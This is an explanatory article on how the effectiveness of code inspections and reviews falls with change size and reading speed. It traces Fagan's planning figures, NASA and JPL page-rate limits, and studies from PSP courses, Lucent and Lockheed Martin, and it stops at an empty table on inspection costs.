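# How code inspection effectiveness falls as change size and review speed grow

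## What is a code inspection, and how is its effectiveness measured?

Code inspection is a formal method for finding defects, here meaning faults that make code behave wrongly. A small group with assigned roles reads the source code, first alone and then together in a meeting, and writes down every defect they find. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the early 1970s. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan recalls that he came from hardware engineering, where teams reading through finished designs had caught many faults that testing had missed. He recalls trying the same thing on software.

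Since then, researchers have repeatedly reported that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects when they read faster or take on more code at once. Limits that programmers still quote, such as 200 lines an hour, are based on those reports. How much to trust the reports depends on what the researchers measured. They cared most about the share of defects found, which nobody can observe directly in ordinary work.

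### The steps of an inspection

A module is ready for inspection once it compiles without errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) divides the inspection into five steps: overview, preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. It assigns the work to a team of four, made up of a moderator and the program's designer, coder and tester. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

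The overview is a briefing on what the material is for and how it fits into the larger system. Fagan thought this briefing necessary for designs but not for code. During preparation, each inspector studies the code alone, using a checklist and a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections.

The team then meets, and one member, the reader, paraphrases the code aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt when something looks wrong. As soon as the group recognises an error, the moderator notes it, with its type and whether it is major or minor, and the reading continues. Nobody tries to repair anything, because the meeting is only for finding errors. Fagan had observed that most teams find fewer errors after about two hours and recover after a change of activity, so he advised at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours.

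In rework, the programmer fixes the errors, and in follow-up, the moderator checks that every error is fixed. If the fixes touch more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan estimated that the whole cycle takes 90 to 100 person-hours for operating-system and similar code.

Later versions kept this structure but changed some details. NASA's handbook page *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* adds a planning stage at the start, in which the moderator uses the amount of material to work out how much meeting time the team needs. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) requires at least three people, who share the roles of author, moderator, reader and recorder. The author may not be the reader, because authors tend to read out what they meant to write instead of what they wrote. Fagan usually gave the reader role to the coder.

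A change in the purpose of preparation matters more for measurement. In Fagan's method, inspectors used preparation to learn the code alone, and they found most of the errors in the meeting. By the 1990s, many inspectors were looking for defects from the start of preparation. Wiegers (1995), in *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, estimated that perhaps 75 percent of errors are found in preparation. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of a compiler project at Lucent Technologies and reported that about 30 percent of the defects were first found in the meeting. If inspectors find most defects while reading alone, their reading speed ought to matter at least as much as the pace of the meeting, and a study that timed only the meeting missed the larger part of the search.

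### How pull-request review differs

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) notes that formal inspections often took too much time to be adopted universally. A lighter practice, pull request review, has largely replaced them. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of edits into a shared body of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The author submits the request, and the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the edits and comment on particular lines, and the author replies and revises. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

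In this sequence, each reviewer opens the change when it suits them and spends as long on it as they like. There is no meeting, no reader sets a common pace, and nobody is responsible for checking that the reviewers have prepared, as a moderator would be.

The aims of modern code review are also broader. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was still the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. Fagan wrote in his 2002 history that adding even one more objective to an inspection makes it significantly worse at finding defects, though he gave no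 figures.

Effectiveness is harder to measure in pull-request review than in formal inspection because less is recorded. NASA has the moderator of a formal inspection record the size of the product, each inspector's preparation time, the length of the meeting and the number of major and minor defects. According to NASA, the hours matter because an inspection on which people spent very little effort has probably missed most of the defects, even if it reported few. A pull request normally records only comments and when they were posted, so researchers have to work out afterwards how long people spent reading and which comments concerned real defects.

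### Size, speed and time

Change size is the number of lines a reviewer is given in one review, but rules for counting lines differ. Fagan counted executable instructions and declarations but not comments, and Porter and colleagues also excluded comments. Under such a rule, a 400-line file with 100 comment lines has a size of 300, and someone who reads it in two hours reviews 150 lines an hour instead of 200. A size or speed limit quoted without its counting rule can therefore be off by a quarter or more.

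Review speed is the number of lines read per hour, either by one person in preparation or by the group in a meeting. Fagan listed separate figures for the two. Session length is the time spent reading without a substantial break. For a review done in one session, the three quantities obey a simple identity:

change size = review speed × session length

Review speed, meeting length and the amount of code covered are linked, so setting any two determines the third. In a standard example from Wiegers, a team that reviews 150 to 200 lines an hour and limits the meeting to two hours can cover 300 to 400 lines. The advice to keep a review under 400 lines therefore follows from the limits on speed and meeting length, not from a separate finding about size.

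The identity also makes it hard for researchers to separate the effects of size and speed. Suppose every reviewer in a company spends about an hour on each review, regardless of the size of the change. Reviewers of 800-line changes then read four times as fast as reviewers of 200-line changes. If they find a smaller share of the defects, researchers cannot tell from the company's records whether size or speed caused the difference. To separate the two, they need a study in which people read large changes slowly as well as quickly.

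### Three measures of success

Effectiveness is the number of defects found in review divided by the number present in the code. Fagan expressed it as a percentage and called it "error detection efficiency", and Porter and colleagues called it the defect detection ratio. Efficiency now usually means the number of defects found per person-hour. The third common measure is found-defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed.

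Suppose one person spends two hours reviewing a 400-line change that contains 10 defects, and finds 6 of them. The review speed is 200 lines per hour and the effectiveness is 60 percent. The found-defect density is 6 defects divided by 0.4 thousand lines, or 15 per thousand lines, and the efficiency is 3 defects per hour. The table compares this review with two invented variations on it.

| Review of 400 lines by one person | Lines per hour | Effectiveness | Found per thousand lines | Found per person-hour |
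|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 defects present, 2 hours, 6 found | 200 | 60% | 15 | 3 |
| 10 defects present, 1 hour, 4 found | 400 | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 20 defects present, 2 hours, 6 found | 200 | 30% | 15 | 3 |

In the second row, the reader reads twice as fast. Effectiveness drops by a third, but efficiency rises because the most visible defects turn up early and another hour would have uncovered only two more. A manager who tracks defects per hour would conclude that faster reading is better. In the third row, the code has twice as many defects and the reader misses 14 instead of 4, but density and efficiency are the same as in the first. Only effectiveness reflects the difference, and calculating it requires the total number of defects, which the reviewer does not know.

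All three measures depend on what counts as a defect. In 1976, Fagan defined a defect as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving its specified results. NASA's standard also counts departures from programming standards. When Porter and colleagues sorted the issues their teams had recorded in meetings, 22 percent needed no change, 60 percent led only to changes for readability or coding style, and 18 percent were true defects, which for them included efficiency problems. Counting every issue that led to a change would have given a found-defect density more than four times theirs from the same meetings.

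### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Reviewers know which defects they found, but the total number in the program is normally unknown, because a complete list would mean that somebody had already found them all. Researchers have four ways to work around this.

The easiest way to estimate effectiveness is to assume that all the code under study has about the same number of defects per thousand lines, so that differences in found-defect density reflect differences in the reviewing. Porter and colleagues observed that this density is always available but inaccurate. Fagan made the opposite assumption, that effectiveness was fairly constant, and suggested ranking modules by errors found per thousand lines to identify the worst ones. If inspections catch 50 percent of errors and one finds 10 in a module, for example, about 10 remain. A found-defect density of 30 in one module and 15 in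 another could therefore mean that the first team reviewed better or that the first module had more defects, and density alone is not enough to tell which. The same ambiguity affects any comparison of fast and slow reviews that relies on density.

A second method is to follow the code through testing and into use, and add the defects that surface later to those the reviewers found. Fagan did this for a business program of 4,439 non-comment statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code together found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8, and six months of use revealed none. The inspections therefore caught 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements, or 82 percent. This figure is an upper bound, because the total omits defects that no test or user has yet triggered. If another 4 per thousand had remained undetected, the true effectiveness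 would have been 76 percent. Porter and colleagues considered this method the most accurate of those they compared, but its results arrive long after the project ends. It can also be hard to tell whether a later fix corrects an original mistake or meets a new customer request.

Experimenters can avoid the wait by seeding, which means planting defects in the code before reviewers see it. If they plant 10 and a reviewer finds 6, effectiveness on the planted defects is 60 percent, with no estimate involved. Experimenters can also give the same code to many people at different speeds, so that differences in the code don't affect the comparison. However, planted defects reflect the experimenter's idea of a typical mistake. They may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes programmers make without noticing, which would raise or lower the measured percentage.

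The last method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals in the wild. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them and sees how many marked ones turn up in the next. With code, two reviewers work independently. Say that the first finds 6 defects, the second finds 5, and 3 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has caught 3 of the first one's 6, or half. If that reviewer catches half of everything, then 5 defects are half of the total, and the total is 10. In general:

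estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

The two reviewers found 8 different defects between them, so about 2 of the estimated 10 remain. The estimate is attractive because it is available as soon as the review ends, but it assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Obvious defects increase the overlap between the reviewers' lists and make the estimate too low. Reviewers who look for different things reduce the overlap and make it too high. If lists of the same length shared 1 defect instead of 3, the estimated total would be 30.

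The formula gives no estimate when there is no overlap, because it divides by zero. Porter and colleagues considered capture-recapture for their Lucent data but rejected it after testing its assumptions, because their inspectors often found completely disjoint sets of defects. Tracking would not produce results for a long time, so they analysed found-defect density, which they had called inaccurate. As a safeguard, they assigned the inspection methods to pieces of code at random, which tends to spread good and bad code evenly across the methods. A company's ordinary review records lack this protection because changes are not randomly assigned to slow or fast review.

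## Where did the recommended limits come from?

The limits go back to a table that Fagan published in 1976 to help managers schedule inspections. For code, he allowed 125 non-comment lines an hour for each inspector's preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. He also set sessions at two hours, with at most two a day, so inspectors could cover 300 lines a session and 600 lines a day.

### Figures for planning

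Fagan's numbers applied to systems programming, meaning operating systems and similar software. In a footnote, he called them conservative and suggested that managers start with them, then switch to their own project's records as these built up. He added that inspections of application programs, such as payroll or insurance software, went much faster.

The controlled study in the same paper compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are less formal group readings usually led by the author of the code. In later testing, the inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than the walk-through code. The paper did not compare fast inspections with slow ones.

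A manager can use a planning figure to estimate how long a team will usually take to inspect 300 lines. A limit is the speed above which reviewers start to miss too much, and finding it requires measuring what they miss at several speeds. Fagan's table gave planning figures, so a team that finished its 300 lines in 90 minutes was ahead of schedule, and nothing in the table implied that it had done a worse job.

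IBM's customer manual *Inspections in Application Development*, first published in 1977, treats the numbers the same way. It repeats the rates of 125 and 150 lines an hour in an "inspection estimating table" and works through an example in which a 300-line module needs a two-hour meeting. It warns that application programmers had recorded much higher rates and that each site would have to draw up its own table. It suggests that inspectors probably can't prepare for more than four hours a day, which at 125 lines an hour is 500 lines.

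### Two faster projects

Fagan's own paper reports a much faster case. Two programmers wrote the insurance program at Aetna, which had 4,439 COBOL statements, and three to five people took part in each inspection. They prepared for the code inspections at 709 statements an hour and covered 539 an hour in the meetings. At those rates, each inspector would need about 6 hours to prepare for the whole program, and the group would need about 8 hours to go through it. At the systems-programming rates, preparation would have taken 36 hours and the meetings 30.

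Fagan judged these inspections very thorough. But the 82 percent of known errors they caught includes errors found in the design inspections, so it does not show what share of errors the inspectors caught by reading the code at 539 statements an hour.

The IBM manual describes another project, PRS, an internal application of about 6,250 statements. The inspectors prepared at Fagan's rate but ran the meetings 50 percent faster. The design and code inspections found 136 major errors, and unit and system testing found 52 more. No others turned up in the pilot installation or the first six months of operation, so the inspections had caught 72 percent of the known errors.

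| Code inspections | Preparation (lines per hour) | Meeting (lines per hour) | Known errors caught by design and code inspections together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan's planning figures | 125 | 150 | not given |
| IBM's PRS project | 125 | 225 | 72% |
| Aetna | 709 | 539 | 82% |

In one systems programming case that Fagan mentioned, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. The fastest readers in these publications therefore had the best result, but this is not evidence that speed helps, because a small business program is easier to follow than part of an operating system and each project counted its errors differently. The results do suggest that no single number of lines per hour suits both kinds of code.

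The PRS team's account also shows that people at the time saw faster reading as an improvement. The team had inspected code more slowly than designs, especially in preparation. They blamed large modules, some of them 200 statements long, and predicted that the rates would "improve", meaning that people would read faster, if programmers kept each module to a page of printout.

### Evidence from inspection records

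In the 1980s, researchers began to look for a relationship between the amount of material inspected and the number of defects found. An early example is a 1981 IBM technical report by F. O. Buck. Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990), in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, write that Buck found fewer defects as the amount of code to be inspected increased. Their summary covers the amount of code but not review speed, and it doesn't give the number of inspections Buck studied or the length of the meetings.

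*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), a Bell Labs paper, used data from several hundred code inspections and from later testing to estimate what the inspectors had missed. Its model relates inspection effort per thousand non-comment lines to inspection effectiveness. Bell Labs used the model to set guidelines for preparation effort and for the number of lines to cover per hour. Unlike Fagan's table, these guidelines were based on a measured link between effort and the share of defects found.

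Effort per thousand lines is related to speed but is not the same thing. For preparation:

person-hours per thousand lines = number of inspectors × 1,000 ÷ lines per hour

Four people who each prepare at 125 lines an hour spend a total of 32 person-hours on a thousand lines. Doubling their speed would cut the total to 16, and so would using only two people at the original speed. A link between effort and effectiveness could therefore reflect team size as well as reading speed.

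Tom Gilb, a consultant whose work influenced the inspection method at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), recommended inspecting about one page an hour. At 38 lines a page, the standard in JPL's documents, that is about a quarter of Fagan's speed for meetings. But a page of requirements can contain much more to check than a page of code, so a limit in pages does not convert directly into a limit for code.

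### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory study

JPL, which runs uncrewed space missions for NASA, introduced inspections in 1987. Kelly, Sherif and Hops collected the records of 203 inspections on five projects between February 1987 and April 1990. One of their stated aims was to verify earlier findings, and they expected to confirm them.

Only 34 of the 203 inspections in the sample, or 17 percent, were of source code. The others were of detailed designs (92), software requirements (23), test procedures (23), test plans (16) and architectural designs (15). Because most of the material was not code, the researchers measured size in pages, and they counted a page with a diagram the same as a page of text.

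The average inspection covered 35.4 pages, involved about five people and took 27.7 hours of staff time. Excluding spelling and grammar errors, it found 4.2 major defects (those that would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement) and 13 minor ones.

Kelly and colleagues then plotted the defects found per page against the number of pages in the inspection, and saw that teams found fewer defects per page when an inspection covered more pages. This was true of both major and minor defects, but the pattern was clearer for minor ones, which would not have made the system fail or miss a requirement. About three quarters of all the defects were minor.

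The researchers describe this result in two ways. In their abstract, they write that increasing the pace of the meeting lowered the density of defects found. Their conclusions refer instead to the number of pages covered in a single inspection, which the plot's horizontal axis also shows, although its title mentions a page rate. The two descriptions would be equivalent if every meeting lasted equally long. JPL limited meetings to two hours, but a shorter document can take less time. A team that covers 10 pages in 40 minutes and one that covers 30 pages in two hours both read 15 pages an hour, but appear at different points on the plot. The study is therefore evidence about size, and about speed only if the meetings were of similar length.

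The mix of documents is a bigger problem. Requirements had far more defects per page than code did. The researchers fitted a curve to the averages for the four kinds of development document:

defects found per page = 3.19 × e^(−0.61x)

Here x is 1 for requirements, 2 for architectural design, 3 for detailed design and 4 for source code. The curve gives about 1.7 defects per page for requirements and 0.3 for code, a sixfold difference. The plot of defects against pages combines all the document types, so if teams tended to inspect requirements in smaller batches than later documents, it would slope downwards even if every team had read with equal care.

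Teams may well have worked this way. NASA's *5.03*, the page on inspections in the agency's online software engineering handbook, recommends 20 pages per meeting for software requirements, 30 for architectural design and 35 for detailed design. A separate plot for each document type would remove this difficulty, but the code inspections alone would have provided little data. They found only 0.022 major defects per page, or one in every 45 pages. If the 34 code inspections were of average length, they found about 26 major defects in total. Most of the code was also reused from earlier work, so it probably had fewer defects left to find.

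JPL also had a rule about pace before the analysis. It is one of ten basic inspection rules listed in the paper, and it requires teams to stay within a range of page rates that gives the best chance of finding errors. Moderators were advised to cover no more than 40 pages. The researchers excluded eleven reports because the inspections had broken some of the basic rules. They do not specify which rules, but if any of those teams went too fast, the exclusions removed some of the most useful cases for testing the rule about pace.

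Finally, the study measured the density of defects found, not inspection effectiveness. Kelly and colleagues did not track the documents through testing to see which defects the teams had missed. The graph also plots defects per page against the number of pages, so dividing by the page count could by itself produce some of the decline.

### NASA's guidance

NASA relied on the JPL result more than this evidence justifies. Its 2013 standard for formal inspections states that teams detect dramatically fewer defects at higher page rates, and cites the 1992 journal version of the JPL study as a demonstration. But that study plotted size against defect density rather than speed against effectiveness, and most of its documents were not code. The standard also cites an analysis of newer projects, which was part of a later effort by NASA to test its own limits.

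The standard's advice is more cautious than its summary of the research. It suggests at most 10 pages an hour for source code, 15 for plans and software requirements, and 20 for designs and test documents. NASA calls each figure a "starting metric" and recommends that projects set their maximum from their own data and experience. The page rates are recommendations, so a project can depart from them without a waiver. The standard expects inspectors to look for defects during preparation but sets no speed for that stage, advising only that they should have enough time.

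On the handbook page, NASA recommends inspecting 500 lines of code per two-hour meeting, with a range of 400 to 600, for teams that have no records of their own. That is 250 lines an hour, two thirds faster than Fagan's figure for meetings. The NASA standard's 10 pages an hour would be faster still, at 380 lines on JPL's 38-line pages, including any comments and blank lines. The handbook page does not specify whether its 500 lines include comments. When a product is over the recommended size, NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013) tells the moderator to divide it and inspect each part separately.

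The handbook also presents JPL's old rule about page rates as a lesson learned from analyzing the results of hundreds of inspections. The 1990 paper words the rule almost the same way, but lists it as one of the rules teams were supposed to follow while the data were collected.

It is not entirely clear which NASA figures a team should use now. NASA's *7.10*, the handbook's page on peer review, tells planners to use their own organisation's figures if they have them, and otherwise to use general recommendations such as those in a 1993 standard. NASA replaced that standard in 2013. A commercial catalogue now lists the 2013 standard as inactive, although the handbook still recommends it for good practice.

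Reviewers often read faster than any of these rates. If JPL's teams covered their average of 35.4 pages in a single two-hour meeting, they read almost 18 pages an hour across all types of document. One study reported about 630 lines an hour as the usual speed in industry, which is two and a half times NASA's target for code and more than four times Fagan's figure for meetings. Aetna's inspectors prepared even faster in 1975, at 709 statements an hour.

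## How much does detection fall when reviewers read faster?

Developers on a training course who reviewed their own C programs at 200 lines an hour or slower found 52 percent of the defects on average, while those who read faster found 42 percent. Paulk (2005) calculated these figures from about 600 reviews in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*. He could measure effectiveness because the developers also logged the defects their reviews missed. Most older inspection records only allow researchers to calculate the density of defects found.

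Records of team inspections are less consistent. At NASA, slow inspections had a large advantage in older projects but almost none in newer ones. In a set of 162 industrial inspections, faster teams found a larger share of the defects, although the difference may be due to chance.

### An illustrative curve

To estimate roughly how detection might decline, suppose a reader has the same small chance of noticing a defect during each second spent on its line. At 200 lines an hour, each line gets 18 seconds. If the reader finds half of the defects at that speed, the chance of noticing any one of them is about 4 percent per second.

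At 100 lines an hour, each line gets 36 seconds, or two periods of 18. The reader finds half of the defects in the first period and half of the remainder in the second, which makes 75 percent. At a speed of r lines an hour, each line gets 200/r of these periods, so:

effectiveness = 1 − 2^(−200/r)

This illustrative curve is not fitted to any data. The table applies it to 1,000 lines of code containing 20 defects.

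| Lines per hour | Hours spent | Effectiveness | Defects found | Defects missed | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 75% | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 29% | 5.9 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13% | 2.6 | 17.4 | 2.6 |

As reviewers read faster, their effectiveness falls sharply, but the number of defects they find per hour keeps rising towards a limit of about 2.8. Fast review looks productive because reviewers spend only the first and most productive seconds on each line before moving on to new code.

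Real reading differs from the curve in at least two ways. Some defects are obvious at any speed, which makes the decline flatter. But many others are invisible until the reader understands what the code is meant to do, and someone who reads too fast to follow the code may find almost none of these.

### Developers reviewing their own code

The best evidence on individual reading speed comes from courses in the Personal Software Process (PSP), a disciplined way of working that developers learn by writing a series of small programs. For each program, they record how long they spend on each phase and, for each defect, the phases in which they made and removed it. They review their code before compiling and testing it, so compiling and testing expose many of the defects that the review missed.

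Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of this data, with 371 and 246 programs, to see whether review speed still mattered after they allowed for the developer's ability and other features of the work. They used both ordinary regression and mixed models. The mixed models allow each developer to have a different baseline, which makes it less likely that a few people who are both slow and skilled account for the whole result. Speed remained significant in both kinds of analysis. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews.

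In Paulk's dissertation, which uses the same kind of data, review effectiveness for C++ programs was 53 percent at 200 lines an hour or slower and 44 percent above that speed, almost the same gap as for C. Judging by the standard errors, about two thirds of the reviews were faster than the course recommended.

Paulk also fitted a regression that treats speed as a continuous quantity. He measured it in hours per thousand lines, so 200 lines an hour becomes 5 hours and 400 becomes 2.5:

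effectiveness = constant + b × (review hours per thousand lines) + terms for ability, program size and coding time

The coefficient b was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the programming language and on whether Paulk left out unusual reviews. Each extra hour of review per thousand lines was associated with a gain in effectiveness of 2 to 4 percentage points. Neither program size nor the developer's ability, which Paulk measured by the quality of the first three programs, had a significant effect on code reviews. The next table converts the coefficients into losses of effectiveness and compares them with the illustrative curve.

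| Increase in speed (lines per hour) | Loss in Paulk's regression | Loss on the illustrative curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 10 to 20 points | 25 points |
| 200 to 400 | 5 to 10 points | 21 points |
| 200 to 1,000 | 8 to 16 points | 37 points |

Measured effectiveness declines much less steeply than the curve, especially above 200 lines an hour. This could be because some defects are easier to notice than others. Suppose developers notice 30 percent of the defects at any speed, never notice another 30 percent, and only the remaining 40 percent follow the curve. Effectiveness would be 60 percent at 100 lines an hour, 50 percent at 200, 42 percent at 400 and 35 percent at 1,000, and all the losses would fall within the ranges in the table. The split is invented and others would fit as well, but it shows how detection can fall modestly on average while falling steeply for the defects that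 need careful reading.

Speed poorly predicts how effective a single review will be. Whether a review was fast or slow accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in effectiveness, and all four variables in the regression together accounted for 8 to 10 percent. Individual reviews typically differed from their group's average by about 30 points. Many found all of the defects or none, probably because a small program often has only a few.

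The data also show effectiveness falling gradually, with no sudden drop at 200 lines an hour or any other speed. This may be why other authors recommend quite different limits. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, about reviews at Cisco, recommends staying under 500 lines an hour. Paulk concluded that slower reviews were generally better but that no best speed was apparent, and he suggested setting the limit for each person or by weighing costs against benefits.

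### What the course data cannot show

The developers in these courses were reading their own programs, so they already knew what the code was supposed to do. A colleague needs time to work that out, so hurrying may reduce a colleague's detection rate more. But authors tend to see what they meant to write, a problem colleagues don't have. The course data cannot show which difference has the larger effect.

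The PSP defects also differed from those in a formal inspection. Fagan's inspectors received code that already compiled, while PSP developers reviewed their code before compiling it. The PSP totals therefore include syntax errors that a compiler would have caught, many of which today's programming tools flag as the developer types. If syntax errors are easier to spot than logic errors, modern reviewers would find a smaller share of the defects that matter than the course figures suggest, and that share might drop more steeply as they read faster.

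The programs were also small. Vallespir and Nichols (2016) studied a later version of the course in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*. They explain that its exercises were meant to be challenging but possible to finish in an afternoon. Reviewing such a program at 400 lines an hour differs from reading part of a large system at that speed. They analysed the last three exercises of 92 developers and found that personal code review caught 62 percent of the defects made during coding. They recommend reading no more than 200 lines an hour, but they did not compare fast reviews with slow ones. Their result therefore shows what developers can achieve with the full process but provides little evidence of how much detection would fall if they read faster.

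Finally, the developers chose their own reading speed. Careful people may read slowly and also find more defects for other reasons, and adjusting for ability only partly corrects for this. Finding defects also takes time, so a successful review tends to look slower than one that finds nothing.

### Team inspections in industry

Paulk extended his analysis to two industrial projects, with mixed results. One was a pilot of the Team Software Process, which applies PSP methods to teams. Five programmers built 15 modules, reviewed their own code and then inspected it as a group. In the individual reviews, slower reading was associated with higher effectiveness (p = 0.045), as in the course data. In the group inspections, speed made no significant difference. But every group inspection went faster than 200 lines an hour, so the project has no slow inspections for comparison.

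The other project was a better test. An organisation with a long record of process improvement had been maintaining a high-reliability system for years, using strict Fagan-style inspections with a limit of 250 lines an hour. Of its 162 code inspections, 31 exceeded the limit. These faster inspections found 72 percent of the defects, compared with 61 percent for inspections within the limit.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). A 95 percent confidence interval based on Paulk's standard errors runs from 2 points in favour of the slower inspections to 24 points in favour of the faster ones. If slow inspection had given this organisation a 10-point advantage, as in the PSP courses, this result would have been unlikely. Preparation speed and team size had no significant effect either.

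Paulk suggests that the organisation had so many other quality checks that a weakness in one did little harm. This could explain why its customers reported almost no problems, but not the inspection results, because every defect that a later check catches lowers the inspection's measured effectiveness. A more likely explanation is that teams went faster when the code was simple. If so, the figures do not show what would have happened if they had rushed through difficult code.

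### NASA's reanalysis

*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) tests NASA's page-rate limits on both older and newer projects. It draws on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres, covering requirements, designs, code and test plans. Many records were incomplete, so only 627 were used to compare page rates with defects.

| Date of inspection | Within the page-rate limit | Outside the limit | Significance |
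|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 115 inspections, 15.6 defects on average | 355 inspections, 7.4 defects | p < 0.0001 |
| 1995 or later | 23 inspections, 4.4 defects on average | 134 inspections, 4.1 defects | p = 0.5 |

Inspections that kept to the limit found twice as many defects as those that exceeded it in the older projects, but about the same number in the newer ones. Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to the limit, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The newer results are therefore weak evidence that the limit had stopped working, but they also gave NASA no good evidence that it still worked.

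A year earlier, Shull and Seaman had reported that the limit helped in both periods. They then discovered that some centres had recorded a meeting's total staff time as its length. A one-hour meeting of five people would appear as five hours, and its page rate would look like a fifth of the true rate. When they corrected the error, the benefit in the newer projects disappeared.

The number of defects found in an inspection also depends on how much material it covers and how long it takes. In the combined data, the slower inspections, which stayed within the limit, found 1.84 defects per page, compared with 0.30 for the faster ones. But the slower inspections took an average of 15.3 person-hours, compared with 5.4, and found fewer defects per person-hour (1.08, compared with 1.75). The illustrative curve shows the same pattern.

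The sixfold difference per page is probably too large for reading speed alone to explain. On the curve, effectiveness falls that far only when speed rises tenfold, from 100 lines an hour to 1,000. The comparison has the same two weaknesses as the original study at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It mixes types of document, and both quantities it compares depend on the page count.

The gap was smaller within a single kind of software. Shull and Seaman had page rates for 164 inspections of software that controls a spacecraft's orientation. The 18 inspections within the limit found 0.52 defects per page, and the other 146 found 0.20. However, the slower inspections found an average of only 2.6 defects each, compared with 4.1 for the faster ones.

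NASA's two-hour limit on meetings did worse than the page-rate limit. The 36 inspections with longer meetings found 23.6 defects on average, while the 644 that kept to two hours found 7.1. A longer meeting gives the team more time to find defects and often more material to look at, so this is not good evidence that people can concentrate for longer than Fagan believed. Some of the long meetings may also have been several short sessions recorded as one, which is why Shull and Seaman discarded any meeting length above four hours. Per hour of effort, the inspections with long meetings found about half as many defects as the others.

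### Preparation time at Lucent

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of preparation time and code size in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999). They analysed 340 reviews at Lucent's optical networking centre in Nuremberg, including 101 code reviews.

The study used path analysis, a set of linked regressions based on an assumed chain of causes. In its model, code size can affect the number of defects found in two ways. Larger code may contain more defects, or reviewers may prepare for longer when there is more to read. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so effects measured in different units can be compared.

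For code reviews, the coefficient from preparation effort to defects found was 0.56, meaning that, for a given size, one standard deviation more preparation effort was associated with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found (all on logarithmic scales). The direct coefficient from size to defects found was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant. Size had a weak effect on preparation effort (0.29), so reviewers spent only a little more time on larger components and must have read them faster.

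Total effort also rises with team size, so Laitenberger and colleagues repeated the analysis with preparation effort per reviewer and got almost the same coefficient, 0.52. The time each person spends reading therefore seems to matter, but the study counted only the defects found, so the share of all defects that reviewers caught is unknown.

These reviewers read very fast. The median code review covered 1,450 non-comment lines and took 8 person-hours, and most reviews had three reviewers. Even if all 8 hours had gone into preparation, each of the three would have had less than 3 hours and read more than 540 lines an hour. The true speed was higher because the 8 hours include the meeting.

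On the illustrative curve, the number of defects found at such speeds also depends almost entirely on the hours spent reading, and hardly at all on the amount of code covered. In code with 20 defects per thousand lines, a reader who covers 1,000 lines in an hour finds 2.6 defects. Covering 2,000 lines in the same hour would raise this only to 2.7, because there are twice as many defects to find but the reader spends half as long on each line, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

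The Lucent data differ from the curve in another respect. Laitenberger and colleagues report that returns levelled off as preparation increased, whereas on the curve they should still be nearly proportional at this pace. The equation they fitted has this form:

defects found = a × (preparation effort)^b, with b between 0 and 1

If the exponent b were 0.5, doubling the effort would increase the number of defects found by 41 percent. The researchers had expected a ceiling and chose the equation partly for that reason. They suggest that reviewers get tired, that deadlines cut preparation short, and that the defects still left after a while are harder to find. This last effect would be expected if some defects are easier to see than others, as the PSP results also suggest.

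### What a missed defect costs

How fast a team should read depends on the cost of missing a defect as well as on how many it misses. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, calculated a best speed from a model of a project at Lockheed Martin. He assumed that effectiveness falls in a straight line:

effectiveness = 1 − 0.00075 × preparation rate

In McCann's linear model, inspection effectiveness falls by 7.5 percentage points for each additional 100 lines reviewed per hour. It is 85 percent at 200 lines an hour, 70 percent at 400 and 25 percent at 1,000. It reaches zero at about 1,330, where McCann accepts that a straight line no longer fits.

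There is little evidence for the line. The project's data were confidential, so the article uses simulated data with the same characteristics. McCann's significance test uses a critical value for seven degrees of freedom, which implies only eight or nine data points. He also measures rate in lines per hour of labour. If that means the whole team's preparation time, as his cost formula suggests, a rate of 91 in a team of four means each person reads about 365 lines an hour. His percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those for individual PSP developers.

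The method is still useful, because it shows what a best speed depends on. In McCann's example, a defect takes 4 hours to fix after an inspection and 20 hours to find and fix in testing, so each missed defect costs an extra 16 hours. The code has 40 defects per thousand lines, and the total inspection effort is four times the preparation effort. For a thousand lines at a preparation rate of R, the costs that depend on speed are:

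inspection labour = 4,000 ÷ R hours

extra testing labour = 16 × 40 × 0.00075 × R = 0.48 × R hours

| Preparation rate (lines per labour-hour) | Inspection labour (hours) | Extra testing labour (hours) | Total (hours) |
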